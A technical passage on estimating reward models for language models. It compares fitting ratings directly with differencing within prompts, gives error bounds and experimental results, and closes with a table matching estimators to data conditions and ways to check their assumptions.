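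An invented example with one feature, response length, shows how this term can bias the estimate. An easy prompt has responses of length 1 and 2 with ratings 8 and 9. A hard prompt has responses of length 4 and 5 with ratings 3 and 4. Within each prompt, an extra unit of length raises the rating by 1. A straight line fitted to all four ratings has a slope of −1.4, because the hard prompt has longer responses and lower ratings. Taking differences within prompts removes this bias.

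Differencing also discards the information in comparisons between prompts. Suppose there is no prompt term, so one straight line describes the average rating on both prompts. If the noise variance is σ², the fitted slope has variance σ²/10 when we use all four ratings and σ² when we use only the differences within prompts. The second variance is larger because lengths differ much more between prompts than within them.

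Lee and colleagues prove bounds that show both effects. They measure the squared error after subtracting each prompt's average reward from both the estimate and the truth. This is half the mean squared reward-difference error for two independently drawn responses. Let there be N_x prompts with N_a responses each, and N = N_x N_a ratings in total. For a class of M rewards of size at most F, and ratings of size at most R, the bounds are of order

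- ε + ((F² + FR)/N_x + σ²/N) log(M/δ) for ratings,
- (F²/N_x + (σ² + FR)/N) log(M/δ) for differences.

Here ε is the mean squared gap between the expected ratings and the closest reward in the class. It is positive when the class can't represent the prompt term, and more data doesn't reduce it. (The printed theorem divides ε by N_x, but the proof and the paper's summary of results do not.) Differencing removes ε and divides the FR term by N instead of N_x. This helps when prompt effects make the ratings much larger than the rewards in the class.

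For linear rewards with d features, the bounds are, up to logarithms and for large enough N_x,

- ε + ε_x d/N_x + ε_z d/N_x² + (ε_a + σ²)d/N + R²α₀²d/N² for ratings,
- σ²d_C/N + R²α_C²d_C/N² for differences.

ε_x describes how the misfit varies with the features between prompts, ε_a how it varies within prompts, and ε_z how it varies in the worst case. All three are zero when ε is zero. d_C is the number of feature directions that vary within prompts, so it is at most d. The constants α₀ and α_C are large when a few feature vectors, or differences between them, are extreme compared with the typical ones. Either constant can be arbitrarily larger than the other.

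Fitting the ratings directly is at least as good as differencing, to leading order, when the reward class can represent the prompt effects. Differencing is better when the prompt effects cause a large misfit. If ε is zero, the leading term seems to favour differences because d_C is at most d, which contradicts the length example. The paper's sharper bound for ratings in the correctly specified case removes this contradiction by replacing d with an effective dimension no larger than d_C.

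In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses each, most responses to a prompt had the same true reward, so few pairs were informative. Without a prompt term, direct regression had lower regret than differencing in all eight simulated problems at every nonzero frequency of informative pairs. Differencing did better when informative pairs were rare and the prompt term was large.

The researchers also fitted linear rewards to frozen features of responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using ratings from three existing reward models. They trained on 800 prompts, tested on 200, and used between 2 and 512 responses per training prompt. With 64 or more responses per prompt, differencing had significantly lower regret for all three sets of ratings. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few developers can get human ratings for 64 responses per prompt, so this result applies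 mainly to automatic scorers. Human ratings may also have prompt effects of a different size. The researchers did not establish whether the same trade-off occurs with Bradley–Terry losses.

### Matching the estimator to the data

The table lists a reasonable estimator for each of the main conditions, but several conditions often occur together. A reward model for language, for example, is usually nonlinear in its parameters, somewhat misspecified and trained on data with weak coverage.

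| Condition | Estimator | Error it controls | Assumption to check | Can data check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, bounded rewards | MLE with a generous norm bound | Reward differences on compared pairs, order √(d/n) | True rewards lie within the bound | Data can only refute it |
| Large reward range | MLE with a wide bound, or none if a finite MLE exists | Ordering of responses and excess log loss | Enough close pairs in every direction | Approximately |
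| Noise-free labels | Constrained MLE within the feasible set | Parameter error, order 1/n | Labels are exact and near-ties occur | Data can only refute exactness |
| Weak coverage | Pessimistic MLE | Regret of the selected policy | The data cover the best policy | Only for a given policy |
| Nonlinear parameters | MLE over a class of functions, with early stopping | Reward differences, not parameters | The class contains a reward close to the truth | Partly |
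| Misspecification | MLE over a convex, bounded class | Distance to the best-fitting reward | The compared pairs resemble those that matter later | Yes, given target prompts and responses |

The guarantees for early stopping assume linear rewards, so they don't cover neural networks, where early stopping is only a practical choice. Self-concordance explains why the MLE can do well without a tight bound when the reward range is large, provided there are enough pairs with similar rewards.

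An analyst can measure coverage without any labels by computing the eigenvalues of Σ and the connectivity degree. The analyst can also calculate the pessimistic MLE's coverage factor for any given policy, but can't use it to confirm that the data cover the best policy, because that policy is unknown.

Other checks use the labels. Ford's condition or a linear program can be used to check whether a finite MLE exists. The estimated Fisher information indicates roughly whether enough pairs are close in reward, and repeated labels on three responses to one prompt can be used to test the Bradley–Terry model. A poor result on held-out comparisons can reveal a bad fit, but a good result doesn't establish that the reward class contains the true reward.

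The bound on the true rewards and the absence of label noise are harder to establish. If A beats C in all of 1,000 comparisons, the difference between their rewards is probably at least 5.8, but the data don't give an upper limit. A single contradictory pair of labels proves that there is noise, but 300 repeated labels on near-ties without a disagreement are still consistent with an error rate of about 1%. That rate is high enough to make feasible-set estimators fail in large samples.
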